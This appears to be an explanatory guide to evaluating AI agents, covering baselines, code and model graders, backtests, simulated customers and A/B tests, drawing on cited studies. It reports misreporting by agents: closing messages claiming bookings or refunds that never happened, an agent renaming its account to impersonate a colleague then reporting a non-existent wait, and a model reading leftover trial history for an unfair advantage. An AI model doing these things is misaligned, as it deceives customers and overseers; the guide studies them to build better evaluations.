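# Evaluating AI agents with baselines, graders and A/B tests

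## The parts of an agent evaluation and the question each method answers

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. While a chatbot might only explain an airline's refund policy, an agent can look up the booking, cancel it and refund the money, changing records in the airline's systems. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks, scoring what it does and comparing the score with a reference point, usually to decide whether a new version should replace the one customers already use. Much of this happens offline, without live users. The rest happens in live use, mainly through A/B tests, which randomly assign real users to the old or new version.

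*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. The rest of the car is the agent harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a team that changes both in one release cannot tell from the score which change caused the difference.

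### The vocabulary, in one flight booking

Most of the terms below follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic. A *task* is one test case with fixed inputs and stated success criteria. For an agent that books flights, a task might be to book a particular customer the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 4 May, in a test copy of the airline's database. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, including the messages, tool calls and tool results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends.

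The last two can disagree. In Anthropic's example, the agent closes with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A *grader* is whatever scores the trial. If no reservation exists, code that searches the final message for the word "booked" passes the trial, while code that queries the reservations table fails it. A grader can also be a person or a language model, and a language model grader is usually called a *judge*. One task can have several graders. An *evaluation suite* is a collection of tasks with a common purpose, such as testing how an agent handles refunds, cancellations and handovers to human staff.

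Some authors call a transcript a trace or trajectory, and a harness a scaffold. Chen and colleagues use "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, while Anthropic uses it to mean the model and harness together, which is also what a customer interacts with.

Failures like the missing reservation are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and code compares the final database with the correct one. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent's closing message claimed a success that the database contradicted. Most runs succeeded, so this comes to roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs. In one example, the agent announced an updated reservation and a $686 refund, but the database recorded neither. Advani classified the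 closing messages by matching phrases in them, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, only 3% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. A second party who can check the state may help, but telecom was the only domain with one, and Advani does not claim to have found the cause.

### Why one answer is easier to test than an agent

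An agent reaches its answer through a chain of steps, and small error rates compound along the chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version of the arithmetic. If every step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent never repairs a mistake, a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. The success rate falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, so it reaches one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A difference of less than one percentage point per step, which a test of single answers could easily miss, can therefore determine whether an agent completes long tasks.

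Real agents depart from this formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a lookup table and a complete plan, and asked them only to keep a running sum. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but their accuracy per turn fell over time. It fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, though the planted errors had little effect on models that reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding only a "useful null model". They point to a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs in which it got stuck in loops and rarely recovered. Averaging such runs gives a middling score that few individual runs come close to.

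The point where a run visibly fails is often far from where it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the failed runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

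Wang and colleagues also retell a run in which an agent changed the state of its environment. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Unlike a bad answer, which a tester can throw away, the renamed account was still there when the run ended, so the next trial has to start from a fresh copy of the environment.

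A tool can confirm that an agent's action went through even when the action was wrong. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, report 1,074 runs of one benchmark in which the agent declared the task done. In 393 of them, the environment held a wrong value and the agent had a receipt confirming that it had set that value. A grader that checked only whether the tool call went through would have passed that step. Agents in this benchmark fill in a puzzle-like grid, so the proportion may not hold for tasks such as booking flights.

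An agent's score also varies between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, but setting it to zero did not remove the spread. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

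Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found the same on individual tasks. They ran 15 models five times on each task, covering general-assistant work and simulated customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Over two years, accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. Inconsistency affects customers more than leaderboard rankings, since a customer usually gets one trial.

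### A support agent with a new version

A hypothetical company has a support agent that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its engineers have built a new version and want to know whether it resolves more conversations than the current one.

An offline task for such an agent might look like the refund example in Anthropic's guide. Code checks that the ticket is closed, the refund exists, the agent verified the customer's identity, the amount was within the limit of 100 and the conversation took no more than ten turns. A judge scores whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed empathy with a frustrated customer.

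Fin, a company that sells a support agent of the same name, reports that in 2024 it tried giving the agent the whole customer conversation instead of a summary of the problem. The judge that checks answers against their sources then flagged a sharp rise in unsupported statements. The agent had started telling customers that it had already processed their refunds, which it had no means of doing at the time. Fin blocked the release and spent about two months on further changes before it had a version that resolved more conversations and made fewer false statements.

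The live measure in this example is the resolution rate, the share of the agent's conversations that end with the problem apparently solved. Fin's own rate rose from around 30% in early 2023 to 76%. According to its *Reporting metrics & attributes*, Fin counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer replies with something like "that helped", and as assumed when the customer leaves without a negative reply or a request for a person. A conversation in which a customer is told that a refund is on its way, types "ok thanks" and leaves therefore counts as resolved even if the refund is never sent. Fin also tracks how many customers start a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. That would catch some customers whose refunds never arrive, but not those who wait a week before checking their bank account.

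### Three questions and two kinds of success

"Is the new version better?" is too vague to test, and each method answers a narrower question.

A *baseline* answers the question "better than what?" If a new support agent completes 80% of its refund tasks, the team can tell little from that number until it knows how the current version, a trivial agent or a human colleague does on the same tasks. One way to compare two versions is a *backtest*, which replays recorded real inputs through both. Fin replays a few thousand past conversations this way and attributes any difference in output to the change. That claim is a little too strong, because some answers would differ even if the same version ran twice.

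A grader checks whether the output meets the standard the team managed to write down. An A/B test is used to find out whether users are better off with a change. Users are assigned to versions at random, so a difference in resolution rate between the two groups comes from either the change or luck, and statistics can estimate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. The result can still mislead if the measure is a poor one, as in the case of the customer with the imaginary refund.

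These questions build on an older distinction in software engineering between verification and validation. Schultzberg and Ottens (2024), in *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, take it from a 1984 paper by Boehm, who separated building the product right from building the right product. *Verification* checks that a change alters the product as intended, and *validation* checks that the altered product has the intended effect on users. For the support agent, verification might check whether the new version uses the earlier messages and no longer asks for an order number the customer has already given. Validation checks whether more customers then get their problem solved.

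Schultzberg and Ottens, who work on search at Spotify, treat verification as necessary but not sufficient for success. If a search engine for music and podcasts returns only music for every query, a team can reject it without a live experiment. Schultzberg and Ottens cite reports from large technology companies that only 10 to 20% of ideas succeed, so they run the easiest checks first.

Even a mature process can miss a lot in those offline checks. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures such as crash rates or session length. No offline evaluation had flagged that harm. These figures cover product changes at a streaming service, so the rates for support agents could be quite different.

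The distinction does not exactly match the split between offline and online evaluation. Schultzberg and Ottens allow for offline validation, such as scoring new search results against past clicks, but warn that it often rests on strong assumptions. A check can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the task as written but, in Anthropic's view, came up with a better solution for the customer.

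The table draws mainly on the accounts by Anthropic and Fin. The baseline has no row of its own because each of these results has to be compared with one.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Who meets the errors | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code graders on a task suite | Fast enough to run on every change | Cheap to run; writing and maintaining tasks takes work | Nobody outside the team | Whether specific conditions hold, such as a reservation in the database |
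| Judge | Under an hour for a whole backtest at Fin | More than code, less than people | Nobody outside the team | Whether output fits a written rubric, as far as the judge agrees with people |
| Human grading | Slow; at Fin, impractical beyond some hundreds of conversations | High, especially for experts | Nobody outside the team | Quality where the standard takes judgement, and whether a judge is accurate |
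| Backtest | About an afternoon | Running both versions, plus grading | Nobody outside the team | How the two versions respond to the same real inputs |
| A/B test | Days or weeks | Enough live traffic, and a version fit to deploy | Users who get the new version | Whether the change moved a live measure |
| Monitoring after release | Continuous, but after the fact | Logging, alerts and regular review | Potentially every user | Which failures occur in real use, though often not why |

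## Choosing the baseline

Suppose an agent passes 62 of the 100 tasks in a suite. An agent that does nothing passes 38, a cheap and simple agent passes 60, and a human expert passes 90. All figures for this suite are invented, here and wherever it comes up again. The agent is 28 tasks behind the expert and only 2 ahead of the simple agent, so it is hard to see what the extra engineering achieved. Neither comparison is enough to decide whether to release the agent, because that depends on how the version customers already use performs on the same tasks.

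### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns an empty answer to every task. It passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, which was more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The empty agent did well because some tau-bench customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. As in tau2-bench, the grader checks the final database, which stays unchanged whether the agent properly refuses or does nothing. Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that an empty agent passes tasks that only require looking something up for the same reason.

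Zhu and colleagues define *task validity* as the requirement that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. They found problems with task validity in seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without resolving any task.

Subtracting the empty agent's 38 passes in the invented suite from the agent's 62 correctly credits the agent with 24 only if it also passed all 38 of those tasks. Suppose those 38 tasks require no change to the database and the other 62 require one. The agent may have left the database alone in all 38 and completed only 24 of the other 62, or 39%. Or it may have completed all 62 and wrongly changed something in every one of the 38. Both agents score 62%, but a company would not want the second one handling refunds. Reporting the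 pass rate for each group of tasks separately distinguishes the two agents.

Beating an agent that does nothing shows very little about quality. But running that baseline takes almost no effort and can expose a broken test before anyone relies on it. A simple baseline is also useful for checking graders, since a judge can be less accurate than a rule that always guesses the most common label.

### A simple agent with the same budget

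A comparison with a simple agent tests whether a complicated design is worth its cost. The best-known example, though now dated, is *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The agents ran their code against example tests, and when it failed, they debugged it, searched for alternatives or wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong.

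Kapoor and colleagues compared the elaborate agents with three much simpler strategies. *Retry* called the same model until its code passed the example tests, up to five times. *Warming* did the same but raised the temperature with each attempt. *Escalation* began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure. Over five runs of each agent, the best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its new agent with any of these strategies on HumanEval.

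If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, retrying raises the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves 60% of problems on the first attempt would then solve 99% within five. Real gains are smaller, because a model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again. Even so, a design that quietly makes five attempts has an advantage over one that makes a single attempt, whatever else it does.

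HumanEval favoured these baselines because its problems are easy by later standards and come with tests the agent can use to decide when to stop. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder programming tasks. A support agent has no such tests, and it cannot repeat an action such as issuing a refund and keep the best result. For that agent, a fairer simple baseline might be the same model with a short prompt and the same spending limit.

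When budgets differ, a team can plot accuracy against cost. The agents that no other agent beats on both counts form the *Pareto frontier*. Kapoor and colleagues add that a team can send a random share of tasks to an expensive agent and the rest to a cheap one. Varying that share gives any combination of cost and accuracy on the straight line between the two. An agent below such a line is a poor choice, because a random mixture of two other agents would be more accurate for the same money.

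Suppose the simple agent in the invented suite costs 5 cents per task and the complicated one 50 cents. Running the whole suite then costs $5 with the simple agent and $50 with the complicated one, so each of the two extra successes costs $22.50. That may be worth paying if each failure takes an engineer half an hour to handle, but not if the customer can try again. The two extra successes may also be luck, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw larger gaps between runs of the same agent.

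Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, later applied the idea on a larger scale. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort, which makes a model write more before it answers, lowered accuracy in most runs. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and its smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have hidden that difference in cost. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5 and o4-mini.

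Measuring the budget was also difficult. Liu recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its published logs and found that the software had counted some model calls twice. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. Because the error did not affect all runs equally, it distorts cost comparisons between agents. For example, if only one of the two costs in the o4-mini comparison were doubled, the true ratio would be about 2.5 or 10, depending on which one, instead of 5. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and posted a warning, but by early November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs.

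### The current version and the previous model

For a release decision, the natural baseline is the version in production. If the new support agent beats it on the same tasks, the team knows that the new version handles those tasks better than what customers have now, but not whether either version is good. A weak baseline makes almost any change look like progress. This matters for results like those of the bank Nubank, whose baseline was a limited first version. It also helps to use the same baseline offline and in the A/B test. The developers of the Copilot assistant used different ones, which makes the two results harder to compare.

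The current version is also the baseline for behavior that a change shouldn't affect. Anthropic recommends a *regression suite* of tasks the agent already handles, with a pass rate close to 100%, so that a drop signals that something has broken. Tasks from a harder suite can move into this one once the agent passes them reliably. Running the same tasks on each version also gives a baseline for response time, tokens, cost per task and error rates.

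To find out why the new version is better, the team has to change one part at a time. Running the old model in the new harness isolates the effect of the model. To separate the model's effect from the harness's, the team needs four runs, one for each pairing of model and harness. Suppose the old model scores 55% in the old harness and 57% in the new one, while the new model scores 58% in the old harness and 65% in the new one (invented figures again). Of the ten-point gain, the new model alone accounts for three points and the new harness alone for two. The other five appear only when the new model runs in the new harness.

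Published results seldom allow even the simpler comparison. When Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier work on their nine benchmarks, only two had results for four or more of their models in the same harness. The same harness can also suit one model better than another, because agents often contain code written for a specific model. LiteLLM, the software the leaderboard used to connect to models, did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first, so a comparison then could have made GPT-5 look worse than it was. A model swap shows a team which model does better in its own harness, and that may be all it needs to know.

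### A human expert

A human baseline supports a more ambitious claim, that the agent does the work as well as the person who would otherwise do it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two models in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for its own employees, so ranking first among models does not show that a model can match a competent employee.

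The expert passed 90% of the tasks in the invented suite, so most of the tasks are possible, and the agent's 28-point gap mostly reflects its own failures rather than faulty tasks. The ten tasks the expert failed are worth checking, because the expert may have slipped or the tasks may be faulty. Anthropic suggests writing a *reference solution* for each task, a known answer that passes every grader. If nobody can produce one, the task probably needs fixing.

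"Expert" can mean many things, however. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the test the AI took. If there was no human baseline, they should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

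Few reports go into that much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and only one stated a time limit. Yet a person with two minutes per question may do far worse than one with an hour. An engineer who has maintained a program for five years will also usually fix it faster than an equally skilled stranger, so an agent can look much better when compared with the stranger.

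Even a careful human baseline only compares the agent with a person working separately. It doesn't directly measure how much a person gains by working with the agent, which is the way many companies use coding agents.

### The same people without AI

To measure that gain, researchers compare people working with AI to the same people working without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's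 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues defined the effect as the average time tasks took with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase.

The developers listed each task before the coin flip, so splitting one job into several small ones when using AI could not inflate the result. The study measured the effect of *allowing* AI, since developers were free not to use it. It also covered large, mature projects that they knew very well, with tools from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

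METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable because the group without AI was becoming less valid as a baseline.

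Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. The missing developers and tasks were likely the ones AI would have helped most, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate AI's benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

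Researchers can keep a no-AI group by setting the tasks themselves instead of letting participants choose. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this in a pilot with 500 participants and four work tasks. It randomly assigned participants to work with or without an early-2025 language model. Participants can't hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI under this design, but set tasks tend to be self-contained and need little background knowledge. METR has also considered assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all their tasks. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would give more of them a reason to refuse to take part and make a real effect harder to detect.

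Evaluators can also ask people to imagine the baseline. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the *value* of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because someone might use AI to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, but that they would never have thought worth building. Since the developers in the 2025 study misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, even the lower figures may be unreliable.

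A language model can estimate the baseline instead. METR (2026) gave a judge 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and asked how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. The staff had chosen which tasks to give the agent, so the savings may not carry over to the rest of their work.

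Researchers can also use an older model as the baseline instead of a no-AI group. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design should be easier to recruit for because nobody has to give up AI. However, the result covers only one task, and the comparison cannot show how much either model improves on working without AI.

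### When the two sides are not comparable

Changing the harness can invalidate a comparison without anyone noticing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models on airline tasks in two harnesses, one written for that benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involved the database, the models scored 13 percentage points lower in the general harness. The gap made general-purpose agents look much worse at specialised work.

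Liu traced the gap to the grader, which ran only if the conversation ended in one of the expected ways. The general agent often sent a closing message and stopped, and the software recorded those conversations as failures without grading them. It had graded only 51% of the general agent's conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised harness. When Liu graded the rest, the general agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed. Much of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes whenever the database is unchanged, which is the weakness the empty agent exposed. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. Liu recommends reporting the share of graded runs beside every score.

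Unequal tuning is harder to spot. In a separate experiment on finding documents to answer questions, Kapoor and colleagues used software to choose worked examples for an agent's prompt. This made the agent substantially more accurate than it was with an unoptimised prompt. If a team spends two weeks adjusting the new version's prompt and leaves the old one alone, its comparison will measure the effect of that tuning along with the effect of the new idea. The old version should get similar tuning, and the final comparison should use tasks that neither version was tuned on.

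A baseline score from a few months ago may also come from a system that no longer exists. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Graders change too. One release of tau2-bench changed the success criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 results flipped and two models swapped places. Re-grading can also introduce errors. For four files of telecom runs, re-grading rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

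The safest course is to rerun the old version alongside the new one, with the same tasks, grader and spending limit. This roughly doubles the cost of the agent runs. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can still re-grade that model's saved transcripts, as long as the team records the grader's version and checks every task whose result has changed.

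## Making the offline test resemble real use

Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison fair, but the result can still mislead if real customers ask for different things or behave differently in conversation than in the test.

### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting a task set with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though teams often put off building one because they think they need hundreds. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect, while a mature agent needs more and harder tasks. The first tasks can come from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks engineers already run by hand. Recorded user reactions are another source, and Copilot's developers used them for their benchmark.

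To find failures, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, suggests collecting about 100 varied transcripts and reading them. It recommends that somebody who knows the customers annotate at least 30 by hand before a language model proposes further annotations, because early suggestions can bias the reader. The reader notes what went wrong, groups the notes into types of failure and stops when new transcripts add nothing new. The guide advises against writing detailed scoring criteria before this reading. In its example, a support agent passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires, and the reader realises how much this frustrates customers only after reading a few conversations.

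Each failure then becomes a task. If the hypothetical company's agent refunded the wrong order, the task might give a test customer two similar orders and check that the agent refunded only the right one. Anthropic's standard requires that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a trial, and that the task description covers everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that an agent could fail because a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A reference solution shows that a task is solvable, but it might not expose this fault, since its author may know where the file belongs. A colleague who attempts the task from the description alone would quickly notice the missing detail. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails all 100 of 100 trials on a task, the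 task is usually broken.

A suite built from failures also tends to be lopsided. If every task penalises the agent for not searching the web, the easiest way to raise the score is to search every time. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude.ai and wrote some tasks where the model should search, such as finding the weather, and others where it should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?" Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests. Tests for a support agent similarly need both refund requests that the policy allows and requests that it forbids.

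Hard tasks belong in a separate suite from the regression tests. If a combined suite has 80 tasks the old version always passes and 20 it always fails, a new version that solves five of the hard tasks but breaks five of the easy ones gets the same score. A *capability suite* consists of tasks the agent mostly fails, so it can show improvement. It stops being useful once the agent passes nearly everything. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks.

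The test environment should work like production, and each trial should start without anything left over from earlier ones. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

Even a well-built set of past failures doesn't show how often customers run into them. A new version of the agent could fix all 50 failures and still get worse at the ordinary questions that make up most of the traffic.

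### Replaying past conversations

A backtest samples that traffic directly. Fin replays past conversations through both versions, then people read a sample of the paired answers side by side, in a spreadsheet if need be. Fin puts this reading first because it reveals failures nobody thought to check for, and those failures suggest the next automatic checks. Judges grade the remaining conversations.

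A backtest also needs less data than an A/B test because it runs both versions on the same problems. In an A/B test, the two versions serve different customers, so one may happen to get harder problems.

The chat-history change that Fin blocked in 2024 shows why it insists on such checks. When given the whole conversation, the agent replied more like a human support rep and even claimed to issue refunds, which it could not do. The change had seemed like an obvious improvement once models became more capable. Fin spent two months fixing the problem through prompt changes, further backtests and reviews. It concluded that without the judge's alert, it would have shipped a worse agent.

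A false claim like that is visible in a single reply, but replay is much less reliable for anything that takes several turns. Suppose a customer of the hypothetical company began a recorded conversation with "Order 48213 arrived broken." The old version asked for the order number, and the customer answered, "I already told you, it's 48213." When this conversation is replayed, the new version, which reads earlier messages more carefully, picks up the number at once and asks whether the customer would like a refund or a replacement. The next recorded message is still "I already told you, it's 48213," so the customer now seems annoyed for no reason. The new version may apologise and repeat its question, and a judge may then mark it down for ignoring what the customer said, even though its first reply was better than the old version's.

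The team could stop each replay after the first new reply, or test every reply separately, restoring the recorded conversation up to that point each time. Both methods miss compounding errors, which are a large part of why agents fail, because the new version's mistakes never carry over into later turns. A third option is to use the recorded messages until they no longer fit the conversation, then switch to a simulated customer.

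### Simulated customers

A simulated customer is a language model that receives a description of a person and a goal, such as returning a broken kettle, and writes that person's side of the conversation in response to whatever the agent says. The delivery company DoorDash builds scenarios from production data, has simulated customers talk to its support chatbot, and sends every tool call to a mock layer that stands in for the real systems. To reduce made-up answers, DoorDash turned failed conversations into scenarios, ran the existing chatbot on them, worked out why it failed, and changed it. Engineers can run hundreds of these conversations within minutes, and the rate of made-up answers fell by roughly 90% before release, according to InfoQ's *DoorDash Builds LLM Conversation Simulator to Test Customer Support Chatbots at Scale* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much the rate fell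 with real customers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulating the customer changes an agent's success rate. They had 451 people play the customer, a role that is normally simulated, in 165 tau-bench tasks, and kept the agent and the grader the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models in the customer's role, up to 77.8% of the time.

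Judging by the transcripts, this may be because simulated customers write differently from people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also left out details. A person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator often supplied a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. A test with such a simulator would not reveal that an agent is bad at asking for missing details. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best of the 31 simulators scored 76, while one group of people compared with another scored 93.

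Similar average success rates with simulated and real users can hide larger differences at particular levels of difficulty. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from tau-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how many of five attempts an agent had completed with a simulated customer, from none to all five, so its average with the simulator was 50% by construction. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the gap at each level averaged 15.1 points, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled in the overall average. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and in only 39.0% on the tasks it had completed three times out of five.

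Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers selected them, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth attempt, whoever the customer is. Selection does not explain the gap on the tasks the agent completed three times out of five. That 60% success rate was below the agent's average of about 68% over all 115 retail tasks, so chance alone should have raised the result.

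Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing only the model that played the customer raised the success rate on all the retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that upgrades its simulator between two evaluations could mistake the effect for an improvement in its agent. The simulator was also less accurate at standing in for some people than for others. Its average error was 11.7 points for US speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often.

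In both studies, people played customers with an assigned goal, so they had little reason to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and asked for the customer's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated messages also weighed up the purchase more often, at 40.1% compared with 21.9% of the real ones. For customers who did buy, the simulated percentages almost exactly matched the real ones. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient mostly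 shifted the error from non-buyers to buyers.

Support customers, such as someone with a broken kettle, have less to decide than people paying for matchmaking, but they give up too. Fin counts many of those who leave without complaining as resolved. A simulator whose customers always stay until their request is met can't predict that part of the resolution rate.

Using a larger model does not reliably make simulated users more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of AI assistants. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with zero meaning no difference. On coding tasks, two samples of real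 users differed from each other by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. One 8-billion-parameter model came closer to real users than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour came closer than using either alone.

Better prompts have not solved the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Training on real customer chats looks more promising. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on telecom support chats. Classifiers easily told real messages from those of GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, but messages from a small trained model clearly overlapped with real ones. But a simulator must also carry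 out its task. In Zhou and colleagues' study, four models that other researchers had trained to behave like people produced success rates below the human figure, probably because they could not follow complicated instructions.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The team should report whether the agents rank in the same order both times. When the team only needs to know which of two versions is better, the simulator's leniency matters less, because much of it raises both scores equally. It still distorts the comparison if the new version's advantage is in handling vague or angry customers, because simulators rarely behave like them.

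### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives live customers' messages alongside the current version, but only the current version's replies reach the customer. This tests the new version on current questions and current company records, whereas in a backtest of last week's conversation, the agent may look up an order that has since been refunded.

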